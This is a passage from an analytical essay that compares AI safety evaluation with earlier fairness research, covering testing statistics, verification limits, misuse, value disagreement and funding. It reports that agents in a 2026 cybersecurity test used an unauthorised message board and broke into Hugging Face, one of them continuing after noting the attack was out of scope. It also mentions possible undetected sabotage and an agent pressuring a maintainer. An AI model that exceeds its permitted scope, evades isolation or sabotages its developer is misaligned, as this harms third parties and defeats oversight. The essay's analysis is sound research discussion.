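A long record of safe behaviour is weak evidence about very rare failures. If a model fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million real tasks. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that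 the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

A mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem, but general proofs seem out of reach. Großmann cites work by Agarwal on checking whether a system has some alignment property for every possible input. For simple neural networks the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. For the most general kinds of system it is undecidable, so no program can always give the right answer. These are worst-case results, and engineers can still verify narrow properties of restricted systems. They differ from the impossibility theorems in fairness because they concern how hard it is to check a property. A court's gap in false positive rates is easy to calculate, and the difficulty is deciding whether it is the right gap to close.

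Smaller failures may partly make up for the missing evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

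Großmann reports that one agent in the break-in wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent knew the limit and exceeded it anyway, so a clearer instruction might not have helped. Its reasoning also suggests that the other agents' behaviour made the attack more likely, which a benchmark of single agents could not have shown. This is closer to Critch's worry about interacting systems than to the usual picture of one disobedient machine.

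Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned just because the result was bad. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have considered that aligned with what they wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging by results would mean relabelling the same act as misaligned. The label could then be used to explain any failure afterwards, but not to predict one. To avoid this, people have to specify the intended behaviour in advance. In the Hugging Face case, the agent had written in its own reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so calling it misaligned doesn't depend on hindsight.

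Incidents also give outsiders evidence to act on. In November, after the break-in that OpenAI called a "warning shot", California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In 2021 a similar complaint about loss of control would have rested mostly on thought experiments.

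But the known incidents are a biased sample, because they involve only systems that people caught. AISI acknowledged, in an account of its sabotage tests, that a sophisticated model might sabotage its developer only when confident of success, and that the institute's current methods might miss this. Many safety researchers fear that kind of system most, and it would leave no record of failed attempts. The two incidents of July 2026 also happened during cybersecurity tests, so they can't show how often agents attack anyone in ordinary use.

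Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, so any conclusion about future models needs the additional premise that the two are similar in the relevant way. For example, a method for supervising models that produce text may not work on models that do something else. If two teams ran the same experiment on today's models and only one claimed that it reduces catastrophic risk, both would have the same evidence for that claim.

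For frequent failures, such as agents exceeding their instructions, AI safety researchers now have evidence similar to what fairness researchers had, and the trap is probably about as dangerous as it was in fairness research. The trap is more dangerous for rare and extreme failures. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered that cost was a bad proxy by comparing it with patients' actual health, but nobody can make a similar comparison for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

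### Is safety a property of a model?

Selbst and colleagues had warned that a risk score can pass every test and still be part of an unfair court. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same idea to safety in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They focused mainly on misuse, pointing out that a phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to click a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To prevent such misuse reliably, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails.

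Other kinds of misuse have the same structure. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask concerns ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to avoid ever helping one. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may even be more effective than spreading false stories, since one study of social media found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

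Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email filters can check where a link leads. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and learn far more about the user's purpose than it could from any single request. They also recommend measuring marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. By that standard, they judge the risk from openly released models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for fake intimate images.

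They acknowledge that their argument has limits. Some material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking and do not analyse those cases fully. A short reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to any blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system.

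Studies of agents support the reply, because they show that an agent's tendency to break rules depends on both the model and its circumstances. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, every model faced the same simulated jobs but violation rates varied widely, so most of the difference must come from the models. Lee and colleagues kept the models the same and doubled the violation rate by changing only the prompts.

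*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream from downstream safety. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, judging a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. Research on large language models is mostly upstream, and studies whether a model can evade human control or produce dangerous content, whatever its context of use.

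The AISI incident involved both. The institute could have protected the software project by disconnecting the agents from the internet, whatever their disposition. But the model's disposition was also a problem, because the model attacked just as often after researchers told it that the target was real. Disposition matters more as containment becomes less reliable, because developers then depend more on agents not trying to get around their restrictions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be unable to communicate with one another.

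Even if every model had a good disposition, the overall result could still be bad. Großmann argues that alignment does not generally carry over from individuals to groups, and he cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents can become more effective at reaching their goals while becoming less aligned. The result also depends on how companies compete and how institutions adapt. This is the framing trap again, except that AI agents now fill some of the human roles in the surrounding system.

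Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow view that safety is a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if this were true, a company could confidently establish before release that its model was safe, researchers could apply their usual technical methods, and liability for harm would be clearer. Fairness toolkits appealed to engineers for much the same reason.

The narrow view also affects what companies look for. Developers have a reason to look for dangerous answers, because they can train the model to refuse and avoid bad publicity. But they are better off not building the strongest possible hacking system around their model, because they may learn that the model is useful to criminals in a way they can't prevent, and would then have to release it knowing this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want independent testers to do this work.

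The formalism trap is at least as dangerous in evaluating misuse as it was in the courts, because a benchmark that counts refusals leaves out most of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. It is less dangerous in evaluating how autonomous agents behave. Judges decided whom to jail, so testing COMPAS alone could reveal little about jailing. Safety researchers fear, among other things, that an agent will tend to exceed its instructions, and they can test the model for that tendency directly.

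### Is survival easier to define than fairness?

The search for a definition of a fair test failed because people disagreed about values. Whether people are alive, or can still switch off a machine, seems more like a question of fact. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research usually assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could tell whether it had occurred. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field.

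These assumptions are reasonable for many failures. Few people need a theory of justice to object to an agent that falsifies patients' lab results. Recent working definitions of misalignment, including OpenAI's and METR's, cover unauthorised or deceptive behaviour whether or not it causes harm. An evaluator can apply such a definition by comparing what an agent did with what it was permitted to do.

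People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and would probably speed up the development of several medicines. Someone with a fatal illness and someone in good health could disagree about whether to release it. They could also disagree about who should decide, since the company would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk.

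"Control" is ambiguous too. A system that obeys its owner perfectly is under human control, but the owner might use it to dominate everyone else. Großmann cites Ball and Hackemann's argument that the methods for aligning models can also be used for censorship and manipulation.

The difficulty is greater when developers try to align a model with human values in general. Großmann separates three problems: choosing a target, finding out what humans want and what an action will cause, and coping with changes in the target. AI systems may cause some of these changes. For example, people who work with agents for years may come to accept machine decisions that they would reject today, and a later survey would then record those decisions as aligned.

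Even a small group may have preferences that no single score can represent. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and giving the better answer a higher numerical reward. Suppose three people rank answers X, Y and Z:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Person 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Person 3 | Z | X | Y |

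Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of rewards can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so any set will contradict the majority on at least one comparison. As in the COMPAS dispute, better data won't resolve the conflict, so someone has to choose which reasonable demand to give up.

Fairness researchers have already had some of these disputes. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed stereotypes from a language system in 2016, they deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations are prejudice and which are part of a word's meaning. The philosophers Gabriel and Keeling propose avoiding such arguments by aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that it replaces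 the search for the right values with a search for a fair process. Safety researchers would then need an account of fairness before they could define their goal.

Critics from the fairness side object to how safety researchers choose which harms to study. Silva and Serena Oduro argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for humanity. The policies in which leading AI companies promise extra safeguards mostly concern weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Under most of them, no level of racial discrimination would require the company to act. Under Nvidia's, however, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an independent ethics committee.

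Silva and Oduro also count 2,182 safety papers, of which only eight mention race in their title or abstract. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study put each paper in a single category and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually have counted as ethics. The company policies are better evidence, since companies chose voluntarily to draw the line there. Deciding which harms deserve emergency treatment is a value judgment, though that doesn't mean the risk of losing control is small. Silva and Oduro are right that companies made this judgment without consulting most of the people it affects.

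A formula has less to leave out when it measures narrow failures with clear instructions than it did in fairness, so the trap of treating the formula as the whole concept is less dangerous. The trap is about as dangerous as in fairness when the claim is broad, such as that a model is "aligned" or "safe enough", and it may be harder to notice. Newspapers reported on the choice between values in the COMPAS dispute, but a safety benchmark can leave a similar choice in its scoring guide, where readers who agree that catastrophe is bad have little reason to look for it.

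### Who wants the work done

Fairness research built on an existing civil-rights movement and body of law. People who lost a job or were refused a loan could complain, organise and sue, and their lawyers were arguing about disparate impact decades before computer scientists defined it. AI safety began with a few philosophers and researchers. Roytburg and Miller attribute much of its later direction to the effective altruism movement, whose donors funded much of the early work.

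Dependence on a few donors invites suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence about language models and biological weapons had come from groups with funding from a few effective altruist organisations. But donors who feared extinction also paid for research on questions that no company or conference wanted, such as the mathematics of agents that don't resist correction. This partly protected the early field from the academic incentives that shaped fairness research.

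Roytburg and Miller describe each side's standard complaint about the other. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. The engineers' complaint reflects the same preference for tractable problems that critics blame for the formalism trap.

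Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They collected 1,770 papers from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories, other organisations and individual researchers, up to July 2025. One of them sorted all 3,550 by title and abstract. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and related harms. Within that group, the most common topic was bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of suitable fairness metrics, so researchers were still searching for a formula. The safety papers most often dealt with technical misspecification, such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks.

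Ethics researchers mainly wanted explanations of AI systems so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Both groups worried about misleading benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of safety papers has been moving closer to that of ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make all papers sound more alike, may be part of the reason.

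The most important difference is that ethics researchers frequently involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do. Part of this gap comes from the study's choice of papers, since FAccT has invited lawyers and social scientists from the start, while most of the safety papers came from technical organisations. But the gap matters for the formalism trap, because defendants and civil-rights groups kept raising what fairness metrics left out, such as whether courts should use the scores at all. The systems that safety researchers study also affect people, including the software maintainer whom a test agent pressured, but these people have no established role in the research.

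Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, so their results can't show whether donors or companies caused these patterns. But commercial incentives differ between the fields. A lender may earn nothing from narrowing a racial gap, while an AI company can charge more for an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files. Companies will therefore pay for some safety work even if no law requires it. This overlap between safety and profit also makes it easier to present ordinary product development as safety work, as Ren and colleagues found with benchmarks that tracked general capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety is defined narrowly, as concerning only catastrophes from future systems, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation of the systems they sell now.

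Companies have the most commercial reason to prevent failures that annoy customers, and the least to prevent failures that would harm outsiders or appear only in rare circumstances. Market rewards therefore make the trap more dangerous, because they add to the pressure from conference reviewing to work on the part of safety that is easiest to measure and sell. Fairness had less commercial demand, so it lacked support when budgets fell, but companies also had less reason to redefine it as product quality.

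Political support for safety is recent and unsteady. California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models while federal agencies were withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

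Fairness rests on older laws that still let workers sue an employer and demand its reasons. The state safety laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold. Safety researchers therefore depend more on companies' own measurements than fairness researchers did, and have fewer ways to make a company explain what its measurements leave out. California's case against OpenAI will test whether a court can demand such an explanation.
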